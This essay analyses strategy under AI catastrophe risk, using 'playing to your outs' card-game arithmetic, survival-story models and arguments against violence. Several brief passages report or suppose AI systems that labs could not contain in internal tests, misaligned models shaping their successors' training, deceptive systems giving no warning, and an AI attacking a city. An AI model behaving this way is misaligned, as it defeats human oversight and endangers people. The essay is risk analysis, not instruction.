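*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Axios, both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might delay its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold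 models back.

These employees can see results that outsiders cannot, though their fears are not a measurement of risk, and people who worry may be more willing to talk to reporters. The employees' reports of models that are hard to control also bear directly on METR's judgement, which covered models from the summer and relied on those models' limited abilities.

Anthropic's answer about internal use matters because a ban on releases would leave the main danger in place. In the August report, Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. A model inside the company can influence how its successors are trained and how researchers judge their safety. Keeping frontier models for internal use would protect the public from misuse but might make this danger worse, since the company would then use its strongest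 models only for the most sensitive work. The 14-day wait addresses this danger more directly than the pause on releases.

### Fixing the triggers in advance

The best reason to set triggers in advance is that people make worse decisions about stopping once stopping has become expensive. Each new model is only a little more dangerous than the last, and the company has usually spent a lot of money on it before anyone tests it. A rule written beforehand also lets employees, regulators and rivals see when a company has broken it. If Anthropic had only promised to be careful, nobody could say that it had met a threshold in November.

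However, the company that writes a rule can usually rewrite it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In early February 2026, it acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating junior research work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, including the commitment that applied regardless of what competitors did. The first event may not have caused the second, and Anthropic gave a serious argument for the change. But advance commitments are supposed to protect against changes made for persuasive reasons just as the commitments become harder to keep.

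Some changes are plainly improvements. Anthropic once planned to strengthen its safeguards when models could survive and copy themselves without human help, then decided that the threshold it had chosen was not dangerous enough to justify this. It has also rewritten its definition of accelerated research progress more than once because such progress is hard to measure. A company that could never revise its triggers would stop for harmless models and miss dangerous ones that nobody had foreseen.

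A sensible compromise would make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, a company could adopt stricter triggers at once, but wait six months and get an outside body's approval before adopting weaker ones. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and its head of scaling policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can influence the board but has no separate veto over them.

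Even a rule that no company could revise would not solve the problem of competition. Anthropic's conditional promises depend on what its rivals have built and how safe those systems are, which Anthropic admits it often won't know. Amodei regards outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. If evaluators worked inside every frontier company, a promise to stop when others stopped could take effect. Governments would still have to deal with any company that refused to admit evaluators.

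### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose, so assigning the burden of proof largely decides whether development continues. With the weak test from the Bayesian example, a developer required to show that the chance of a hard world was below 5% would need 42 clean results in a row, even if every result were independent. A regulator required to show that a hard world was more likely than not could never do so with clean results, because they never raise its probability above 27%.

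For most technologies, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments could justify almost any restriction if imagining a disaster were enough. But developers of frontier AI have most of the evidence, choose which tests to run, and can withhold the results. If the government has to prove danger, developers also have less reason to look for it.

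A short, unnecessary delay would also do much less harm than a catastrophe. Based on Bostrom's figure for deaths worldwide, a three-month delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.2% of people alive, assuming superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death. A three-month delay to develop a better test is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points.

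The developer should therefore have to make the case for safety before taking steps that are hard to reverse, such as letting a new model run much of its AI research or publishing a model for anyone to download. Ordinary products built on existing models do not need such a case. The standard must be one a safe model could meet, or the requirement amounts to a permanent ban. Public funding for better tests would help, since tests that separate safe models from deceptive ones are useful to both sides of the debate.

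Anthropic already accepts part of this. It recommends that frontier developers make strong arguments that their systems are safe, and that third parties decide whether those arguments are good enough. Under its own policy, though, the chief executive and the head of scaling policy make that decision. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks other companies are already creating.

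## Planning for the worlds where action can still matter

People who expect a catastrophe whichever strategy the world chooses could conclude that nothing they do matters. They could instead ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and prepare to take advantage of it if it happens. People in AI safety call this "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games.

### Where the phrase comes from

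In *Magic: The Gathering*, two players use creatures and spells to reduce each other's life total to zero. An out is a card or event that a losing player needs to win. Wizards of the Coast (2015), the game's publisher, advises players who are behind to identify their outs, then play as though one is about to turn up.

Davis's *Playing From Behind* explains a famous play by Craig Jones in the semifinal of a professional card game tournament in 2006. Jones was losing and held a spell that could either destroy his opponent's best creature or damage the opponent directly. The cautious play was to destroy the creature, but Jones would then have needed several good draws while his opponent drew nothing useful for many turns. He attacked the opponent instead. The spell also hurt Jones, so he was sure to lose on the next turn unless he drew one particular card, and he drew it. Davis thinks the play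 had a more than 90% chance of failing but was still clearly correct, because the cautious play needed even more luck.

In a hypothetical card game, a player is set to lose next turn. The deck has 30 cards left, and 3 of them would win the game, but only if the player attacks now to weaken the opponent first. Attacking therefore wins 10% of the time. Defending keeps the player in the game a little longer but never wins.

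The player should attack, even though attacking usually fails. The player loses on the 27 unhelpful draws whether they attack or defend, so those draws give no reason to defend. Attacking would still be right if only one card could win, but the choice wouldn't matter if no card could. StarCityGames' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a player with no winning card, who needs at least three more draws to win but will lose in two turns.

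In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) applied the idea to AI after Eli Rose suggested the comparison with *Magic*. Ladish was replying to an essay in which Yudkowsky came close to conceding defeat and proposed that people aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever most improved humanity's odds, however bad they were. Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the name depressing. A good card player who is losing knows that most such games end in defeat, but keeps looking for a way to win.

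Ladish also pointed out that a *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, while nobody has a list of the events that could save humanity. Playing to your outs might therefore mean spending most of your time looking for them, such as alignment methods that could work or policies that would allow more time. One commenter on the post knew of no outs and was working on things that an out would probably require.

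### Why some worlds drop out

The card player's reasoning applies to any choice between two actions, a and b. Let a "world" be everything that the choice can't change, such as the order of the cards in the deck. P(w) is the probability of world w, and U(a, w) is how good the result is if someone chooses a in that world. The expected value of a is

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible worlds. Subtracting the same sum for b gives the difference between the two actions:

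Σ P(w) × [U(a, w) − U(b, w)]

If both actions do equally well in some world, the bracket is zero and that world drops out, however likely it is. In the card game, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The advantage of attacking over defending is then

0.1 × (1 − 0) + 0.9 × (0 − 0) = 0.1

This is easy to misuse. The worlds that remain keep their original probabilities, so the player still has only a 10% chance of winning. That makes no difference when attacking has no downside, but it matters when there is one. Wizards of the Coast mentions that a player might concede a game to hide information for a later one. Suppose attacking would reveal a card and lower the player's chance of winning an equally important later game by 15 percentage points. That loss would outweigh the 10 points the attack adds to the chance of winning the current game. A player who pretended that the winning card was certain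 to come would think the attack added 100 points, and would attack when it was a mistake.

A comment on Ladish's post makes the same point about AI. A drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but it might not be if the improvement is only 0.02 points, even if nobody can think of anything better.

The sum also includes worlds where an action does harm. Suppose 4 other cards would save the player after defending but would come too late after attacking. Attacking then wins on 3 draws and defending on 4, so the player should defend. Someone who looked only for ways an attack could succeed would miss this. Another participant in the discussion gave a common version of the problem, in which things may not be as bad as they look. If that is one of your outs, ordinary careful play is usually better than a desperate gamble.

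Which worlds matter to a choice depends on the actions someone is comparing. Suppose the player has decided to attack and is choosing between a small attack and a large one. The 3 winning cards were the whole reason for attacking, but they would win after either attack, so they don't affect this choice. If one other card would win only after the large attack, only that card now matters.

The three-world model works the same way. Easy worlds drop out of a comparison based on catastrophe risk alone, because no strategy changes the result there. In a middle world, an attempted halt with a 20% chance of success leaves a 40% risk and careful development leaves 20%, so trying for the halt is 20 points worse. In a hard world, the attempt leaves an 80% risk and careful development leaves 100%, so trying for the halt is 20 points better. In percentage points, the halt's advantage is

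20 × P(hard) − 20 × P(middle)

That is why the halt was the better choice only when a hard world was more likely than a middle one.

Suppose someone gives a middle world a 60% chance and a hard world 10%. By the formula, trying for a halt would raise the overall risk by 10 points, because they would give up the benefits of careful development in the worlds they think most likely. They might make this choice if they reasoned that a middle world will probably turn out all right anyway, so they should plan for the hard one.

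Which worlds matter depends on which options are being compared. Careful development and ordinary regulation both succeed in an easy world and fail in a hard one, so the choice between them matters only in the middle world. If delay counts as a harm, easy worlds also matter in any comparison that involves a halt, because a halt there gives up the benefits of AI without preventing a catastrophe.

In the card game, every loss is also equally bad. Wizards of the Coast asks a player who is walking the plank, "do you really care how long the plank is?" People facing extinction would care a great deal about how much time they had left. Cappelen and colleagues point out that even if every way of surviving will fail, people should still try to delay the catastrophe.

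### Log odds and the logistic curve

Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are the logarithm of that:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. An 80% chance has odds of 4. To turn log odds back into a probability, using natural logarithms, one uses the logistic function:

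p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Its graph is shaped like a stretched S, almost flat when success is very unlikely, steepest when the chance of success is 50%, and almost flat again when success is nearly certain.

The log-odds scale makes small differences between very low or very high probabilities easier to see. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) uses it for this reason when discussing layers of protection against extinction. Chances of 0.01% and 0.1% both look close to zero, but in log odds they are as far apart as 50% and 91%.

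If a piece of work doubles the odds of success, how much it raises the probability of success depends on the starting probability.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The same work is worth about 17 times as much at 50% as at 1%. For very small improvements, the ratio is about 25.

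There is reason to expect real work to change the log odds by roughly the same amount everywhere on the curve, though this is not guaranteed. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some unknown threshold. Someone who is almost sure that the threshold is far out of reach, or that researchers passed it long ago, will expect a little more research to change hardly anything. Someone who thinks the threshold could easily be just ahead will expect the extra research to help most.

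Effort therefore matters most when the outcome is in doubt. This gives people with moderate estimates of the risk a particularly good reason to work on the problem, but people with more extreme estimates have reason to work on it too. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% would save 80 million lives on average.

The value of a person's work also depends on what others do. If the chance of success starts at 1%, doubling the odds seven times raises it to 56%. The first doubling adds 1 percentage point and the last adds 17. Work that looks nearly useless by itself may be worth a lot if many other people are also making progress. Ladish expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others were unlikely. Suppose a plan needs four things, each with a 20% chance. Doubling the chance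 of one raises the plan's overall chance from 0.16% to 0.32%. In a world where the other three have already happened, the same work raises it from 20% to 40%.

Log odds are a good way to measure progress but a bad way to choose between gambles. Suppose a safe plan has a 4% chance of success, while a risky plan is equally likely to have a 1% or a 9% chance, depending on something nobody yet knows. The risky plan is better because it succeeds 5% of the time on average. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of about 3%, so anyone maximising average log odds would choose the safe plan. The value-difference formula uses ordinary probabilities, so it correctly favours the risky plan.

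The table is also useful to optimists such as Carla, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. She is in the position of a card player who is far ahead. Wizards of the Coast advises such a player to think about how the opponent could still win and guard against that, since almost any play wins otherwise. Carla and someone who is certain of doom should both look for the worlds where their choice changes the outcome. But Carla has more to lose from burdensome precautions, because she would bear the burden in all the worlds that would have gone well anyway.

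### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, is essentially a list of ways humanity could survive powerful AI. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that debates about AI usually start by assuming that humanity survives, then ask how likely a disaster is. Cappelen and colleagues instead start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it.

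| Way to survive | Main difficulty | What it suggests people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI | AI keeps improving and can help to improve itself | Little about extinction; work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans such AI | Every competitor gains by continuing while others stop | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
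| Alignment: the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy humanity | AI may compete with people for resources and resist their control | Do alignment research, and treat AI systems well enough that they will cooperate |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks build up | Prevent accidents, and build better tools for monitoring and shutting down AI |

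The possibility of a technical plateau is irrelevant to most decisions about safety, because humanity survives a plateau whether or not anyone acts. Progress in 2026 has also made it harder to expect one soon.

"Alignment" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of the debate. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and ignored people would count as aligned. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for long, because companies would have no use for such a system and would go back to building useful ones. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they haven't shown that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries often have conflicting goals without wiping one another out. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have some sympathy with this objection, but answer that countries restrain one another partly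 because each can do the other serious damage, and people might be unable to do serious damage to an AI far more powerful than they are.

Oversight looks difficult partly because the paper covers a few thousand years. If safeguards failed once every thousand years on average, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first thousand years and a 5% chance of surviving three thousand. The paper's estimates are therefore not comparable with estimates for the next decade.

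In Cappelen and colleagues' calculation, if each of the four has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If each of the four steps has a 10% chance of success, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk falls to 0.01%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore lead to very different estimates of the total risk.

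The calculation can also show where work would do most good. Among the paper's examples is an "alignment fan", who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The overall risk is 21.6%. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of a ban by 10 points. The extra chance of a ban saves humanity only in worlds where there is no technical plateau and where alignment and oversight would both have failed. Those worlds have a probability of

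0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%

so the campaign lowers the risk by 2.7 points. Raising the chance of alignment by 10 points would lower it by 4.3. The "cultural plateau fan", who gives the four a 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance, would get 6.8 points from the campaign and 6.0 from the alignment work.

In this model, an improvement of a given size does the most good when it goes to the strongest safeguard, although people often assume they should strengthen the weakest. Improving one safeguard matters only when all the others fail, which is most likely when the others are the weaker ones. However, it may be much easier to add 10 points to one safeguard than to another.

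Each safeguard's chance of failure must also be conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Suppose there are four safeguards, and the world has an even chance of being well governed, in which case each works 90% of the time, or badly governed, in which case each works 10% of the time. The risk that all four fail is about 33%, the average of 0.01% in the well-governed world and 66% in the badly governed one. Each safeguard has a 50% chance of working overall, so treating their failures as independent would give a risk of only 6.25%. Nearly all of the actual risk is in the badly governed world, so better safeguards would help most there.

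There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Leonard Dung, another critic of the paper, suggested one it had left out, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones hold back the rest. If a fifth way had a 20% chance of success when the others failed, the pessimist's 66% would fall to 52%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method can give only an upper bound on the risk, but think their list covers most of the main possibilities. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. People can list those reasons because they have been to many parties, but they have no comparable experience of surviving superintelligence.

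### Whether preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

The four ways of surviving can conflict, because work that prevents accidents may also prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a story they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, an AI system tries to destroy a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Because the city is unharmed, nobody intervenes in AI development. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

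The paper describes other routes to a ban. Governments might decide after careful debate that the technology is too dangerous, or AI systems might persuade people to stop. But an accident could convince sceptics and give rival countries an obvious point at which to stop together. It would have to frighten people without destroying civilisation's ability to act. It would also have to be clearly the AI's fault and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but hardly anyone proposes banning cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

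Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use any accident to build support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may be unnecessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies would describe a small accident as a technical glitch, a very large one might come too late, and, worst of all, a deceptive system might give no warning.

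Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want people to respond effectively to accidents, and that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them in any morally important sense. This answers most of the ethical objection, but it fits less well with their argument for preferring liability to licensing, which relies on liability preventing fewer accidents.

The case for tolerating AI accidents because they might lead to a ban is weaker than rough arithmetic can make it look. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people but make a ban 1 percentage point more likely, and a ban would lower the risk of extinction by 20 points. On average, the accident would save 16 million lives. But nobody could measure a 1-point effect on the chance of a ban, or even be sure that it was positive, since a frightened government might take over the AI companies and race ahead in secret. The direct deaths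 are much more certain, and safety work that prevents them may also help prevent a larger disaster.

The conflict is smaller than the Crucial Scenario suggests. Humanity dies in that scenario because nobody responds to the near miss, but Cappelen and colleagues themselves think a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. If incident reports were mandatory, developers could prevent an accident that would put a city at risk and still have to publish exactly what the system tried to do. Near misses may not have much effect, though. After the OpenAI agents' attacks in 2026, Amodei called for slower progress, but no government imposed a ban.

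Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses from rapid automation to anger workers in many countries at once, and think unions could turn this anger into pressure for a ban. Companies would find it harder to dismiss mass job losses as a glitch. But the plan might mean letting automation go faster, or even encouraging it, so that workers feel the harm soon enough to organise. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and could bring authoritarians to power instead.

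Cappelen and colleagues doubt that speeding up automation to provoke labour unrest would halt AI. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently stopping automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence over China, and the more a country relies on AI, the harder AI becomes to give up. These are strong objections to speeding up automation, but weaker objections to having a proposal ready in case unrest comes anyway, since preparing one does no harm if none comes.

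### Preparing for a halt or making AI safer

A person with a very high catastrophe estimate can use this reasoning to support either a halt or safety work at the frontier, depending on which way of avoiding catastrophe they think is more likely and how much they can do to prepare for it.

A sudden rise in political will is one development that could still make it possible to avert catastrophe. MIRI (2024) saw "a glimmer of hope" for such a rise when it turned to policy work, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A also depends on one.

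Alignment may also turn out to be tractable enough that a few more years of good research would prevent catastrophe. Ladish's post mentions both kinds of work.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that alignment is tractable. If it is, the risk of catastrophe without a halt is 60%, and more safety research at the frontier would lower it to 45%. If it isn't, the risk is 92%, and only a halt can lower it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that governments become willing to stop AI development. If they have a draft treaty, a register of chips and trained inspectors by then, they have a 60% chance of achieving a halt, which would remove the whole risk. If they start from nothing, the chance is 20%.

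Preparing for a halt raises the chance of one by 4 percentage points, since it adds 40 points in a situation that has a 10% chance of arising. This lowers the overall risk by 4% of 92%, or about 3.7 points. The research lowers the risk by 15 points in a situation that has a 20% chance of arising, or about 3 points overall, so preparing for a halt is slightly better.

Suppose the chance of a surge in political will is 5% instead of 10%. The value of preparing for a halt falls by half, to about 1.8 points, which is less than the value of the research. The case for working on a halt is now weaker, even though the person's overall catastrophe estimate before any of this work is slightly higher, at about 91% instead of about 90%.

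These figures leave out the harm that frontier work might do. If it sped up the race and cut the chance of a surge in political will from 10% to 8%, it would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk in a world that hadn't prepared for a halt, and 1.1 in one that had. Joining the race would therefore do more harm in a world that was better prepared for a halt. Alignment researchers could avoid some of this harm by working on methods that don't need the newest models.

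The two outs can also help each other. Sterri and Skjelbred count a temporary moratorium as a kind of ban, and its main benefit is extra time to work on alignment and oversight. Research that needs another ten years is nearly worthless if superintelligence is two years away, but during a halt, that research could eventually make it safe to resume development.

Timing also matters. In the card game, the player has to attack before drawing the winning card. Governments likewise have to start tracing AI chips before political will surges, but they can probably leave the wording of a treaty's minor clauses until later. Alignment researchers have a similar reason to start years-long experiments early and put off those that a better model could soon do in a week.

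## How planning for hopeful worlds goes wrong

Playing to your outs is good advice for card players who know what is in the deck and that they are losing. People planning for AI aren't sure of either, and they can easily mistake a plan for an out because they want it to work. Yudkowsky warned about this in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", the essay Ladish was answering.

Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on April 1, 2022, and readers argued about how much of it was a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with more dignity. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with his approval,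 that only the title and that last exchange were jokes. MIRI had not adopted such a strategy, but the pessimism and the advice were sincere. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recalls hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on days other than April 1.

The imaginary reader also has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are good arguments that the scheme can't work, but the reader reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well act as if it will work. This sounds much like the card player's reason for attacking. Yudkowsky rejects the reader's argument, mostly because of what happens when real people reason this way.

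### One convenient assumption after another

Someone who assumes one unlikely thing to have a plan often has to assume another soon after. When a new problem comes up, they tell themselves that if it is real they are doomed, so they may as well suppose it isn't. Yudkowsky thinks people seldom notice how often they do this, let alone keep count.

The probabilities shrink quickly. Suppose a plan needs five hopeful assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true even if the ones before it are:

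0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%

Each assumption may have felt reasonable, but the planner is now preparing for about one world in 400. If the plan lowers the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points in those worlds and has no effect elsewhere, it lowers the overall risk by 0.12 points. Dull work that lowers the risk by 1 point in half of all worlds lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points, about four times as much.

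Yudkowsky says that if there were a case for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so only once. This limit is mathematically too strict, because two assumptions that are each 90% likely are far more likely to both be true than a single assumption that is 10% likely. But it is sensible for people who aren't tracking the combined probability of their assumptions.

Ladish accepts that talk of outs could encourage this habit, and distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. A person with no real out shouldn't pick the nearest thing to one and try to make it work. The advice to work on one step of an unlikely plan applies only to steps that any successful plan would need.

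This distinction is useful because the overall probability of an assumption matters less than how often it holds in the worlds where humanity survives. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 2% chance of survival. Someone invents a reliable test for deceptive AI in only 5% of worlds, but these include every world where humanity survives. A particular company builds superintelligence first in 30% of worlds, but in only a fifth of those where humanity survives. A plan that relies on the company gives up four-fifths of humanity's chance of survival, while a plan that relies on the test gives up none, even though the test is less likely to be invented than the company is to build superintelligence first.

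Few steps are essential, though. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive, and a permanent ban would make even the test for deception unnecessary. When people call a step essential, they may mean only that their own plan needs it.

### Openings nobody planned for

A planner who makes only one hopeful assumption may still choose the wrong one. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something turned out better than he expected and people were ready to use it. He thinks survival is much less likely to come from the particular piece of luck that somebody was counting on.

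Suppose 20 independent lucky surprises are possible, each with a 0.5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is nearly 10%, so people who could use any of them are about 19 times as likely to get one they can use as people who have prepared for only one.

This favours preparations that would help with many kinds of good luck. In late 2021 Yudkowsky suggested building a team of trusted people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them, because a world that got lucky would plausibly need such a team. A reader of Ladish's post compared this approach to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

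Yudkowsky also thinks people should heavily discount their hopes. When engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes rather than reaching its target on half the expected fuel. He wrote that in a field as new and hard to test as alignment, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none, and one that seems certain even to him might have a 50% chance. These figures are his judgement and can't apply to everything people do about AI. Someone with a new method for aligning a superintelligence at the first attempt should discount its chances steeply, but someone who wants governments to count AI chips need not.

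Later events supported Yudkowsky's point about unforeseen openings, but counted against his 2022 forecast that nobody would listen, in the end, to the people who understood the danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that a congressman held up his and Soares's book in Congress in January 2026. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he recalls telling the people behind a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added limits on exporting AI chips to the proposal, and he was amazed that his words might have made any difference. It was a small success, but someone who had given up on politics in 2022 to pursue a technical long shot would have missed the chance to influence the proposal.

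### When the player may not be losing

In the discussion of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one participant wanted a much stronger warning that nobody knows all the real outs. People may mistake something else for an out, and they may be able to think of only a small share of the outs that exist. A desperate move could ruin chances that the person making it never noticed. Another participant concluded that people should not play to their outs until they are extremely sure they have identified them all, which in practice means never. Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody will have found some and played to them.

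Nobody can know every out, but a sensible player only needs to allow for the chance of being wrong about the game. In the original card example, attacking won 10% of the time and defending never won. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the opponent is weaker than the player fears, and that defending wins if so. Attacking leaves the player exposed, so it still wins only on the same 10% of draws.

| | Opponent as strong as feared (85%) | Opponent weaker than feared (15%) | Overall chance of winning |
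|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Defend | 0% | 100% | 15% |

The player is probably losing but should defend anyway. The player should attack only if they are more than 90% sure that the opponent is as strong as feared.

Experienced card-game players make this mistake. In Star City Games' *In-Game Positioning*, the writer describes being convinced that one well-known deck couldn't beat another, and so feeling behind as soon as the opponent made an ordinary early play. It was far too soon to tell who was winning, but the writer kept playing as if the game were nearly lost.

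People who are nearly certain of an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake. Suppose the risk is 98% in a doomed world, and a drastic plan would lower it to 95%. In a hopeful world the risk is 30%, but the plan would raise it to 50% by destroying trust between companies and governments. Someone whose overall estimate is 95% gives the hopeful world about a 4% chance and calculates that the plan would lower the risk by about 2 points. If the evidence supports an estimate of 80% instead, the hopeful world has about a 26% chance and the plan would raise the risk by about 3 points, even though most people would put both estimates in the same risk regime.

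Researchers at MIRI disagreed by more than that. When one of them surveyed the others in 2021, the five who replied gave estimates of the chance of failure ranging from 66% to 98%.

Some people argue that the first careful company to build highly capable AI should use it to shut down every other project by force, for example by hacking rivals or destroying their chips. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) accepts that such AI could cause human extinction, and that a rival left alone would probably build an unsafe version eventually. But it argues that the company doesn't have to do everything itself. The company could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders could help regulate the industry.

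The plan can also do harm before anyone carries it out. Rivals who fear an attack will race harder and take more risks, and a team recruited to fight the rest of the world will find it hard to work with anyone else. One commenter replied that supporters of the plan hadn't made a logical error and were just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act. If so, they are like the card player, and the plan makes sense only if they are nearly certain that governments won't act. This mistake is less of a danger for people campaigning for a halt by law, because voters can refuse if they think the campaigners are wrong, and a later government can repeal the law.

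The danger grows with the number of people who could act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if several well-meaning agents each act on their own judgement, somebody will take a risky initiative more often than is best. Suppose 20 groups consider a harmful plan, and each has a 90% chance of seeing that it is harmful. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one group goes ahead. The paper proposes a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone.

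Ladish thought that having too few people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than having people come up with dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of every plan was bad for motivation. A commenter answered that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people drawn to dangerous plans could outweigh many inspired to make good ones. The best response to both worries is probably to encourage people to look for plans, but expect them to show any drastic plan to people who disagree with it before acting on it.

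### Violence and deception

Ladish argues that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs does not justify carrying out a bad plan. This is a reply to people who might think that anything is permitted if everyone is about to die.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay makes a similar argument against lying, whether to keep the public calm or to raise money by exaggerating how much hope there is. If an unexpected chance to prevent catastrophe appears, people who understand the danger will need others to believe them and cooperate quickly, and anyone they have deceived will have little reason to. By the same reasoning, campaigners shouldn't overstate the risk to win support for a halt, since they may need the public to believe a more specific warning later.

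On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point sees this and another incident that month as possible signs of a recurring pattern of violence against new technologies.

Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence could not stop AI. If someone removed an executive or a researcher, another would take over the work, and if one company failed, its rivals would buy the chips it had wanted. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He argued that only a worldwide ban would help, and that attacks make such a ban less likely by frightening the public and politicians whose support it needs.

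Being more certain of doom doesn't change this, because an action that does no good in a doomed world is no more worthwhile when that world is more likely.

Yudkowsky does think governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He sees an important difference between this and an attack by an individual, because people can learn the law in advance and avoid punishment by obeying it.

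*You can't trust violence*, another response to the April attack, adds that governments could use violence to justify a crackdown on dissent, or start treating AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. It cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan suggesting that nonviolent movements are generally more effective, but notes that they studied campaigns for independence or regime change, so the findings may not apply to a narrower goal. Some of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that violent revolutions have succeeded, but his main argument doesn't depend on the historical record, because a revolution has to win in only one country and a ban on superintelligence has to hold in all of them.

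These arguments don't settle whether someone should break a moral rule if doing so really would save the world. Yudkowsky thinks breaking one never does so in practice. He compares people who believe they have found an exception to a film villain explaining a grand scheme that the audience can see will fail. Desperate people are likely to misjudge whether their own case is an exception. That is a good reason to treat the rules against violence and deception as fixed, apart from the wrong done to the victims.

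### A practical test

People can catch many of these mistakes by writing a plan down. They should list all its assumptions, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones are true, and multiply those probabilities. Then they should look for worlds in which the plan does harm, and compare its net effect with that of less dramatic work that would help in many worlds.

Suppose an organisation is thinking of spending this year's whole budget on a campaign for a global halt, because it expects a serious AI accident to win over the public. The figures below are invented.

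| Assumption | Chance, if those above it are true |
|---|---|
| A serious accident happens this year | 30% |
| The public blames AI, not a fault that engineers can fix | 50% |
| The campaign persuades governments to agree to a halt | 30% |
| The halt lasts long enough to matter | 40% |

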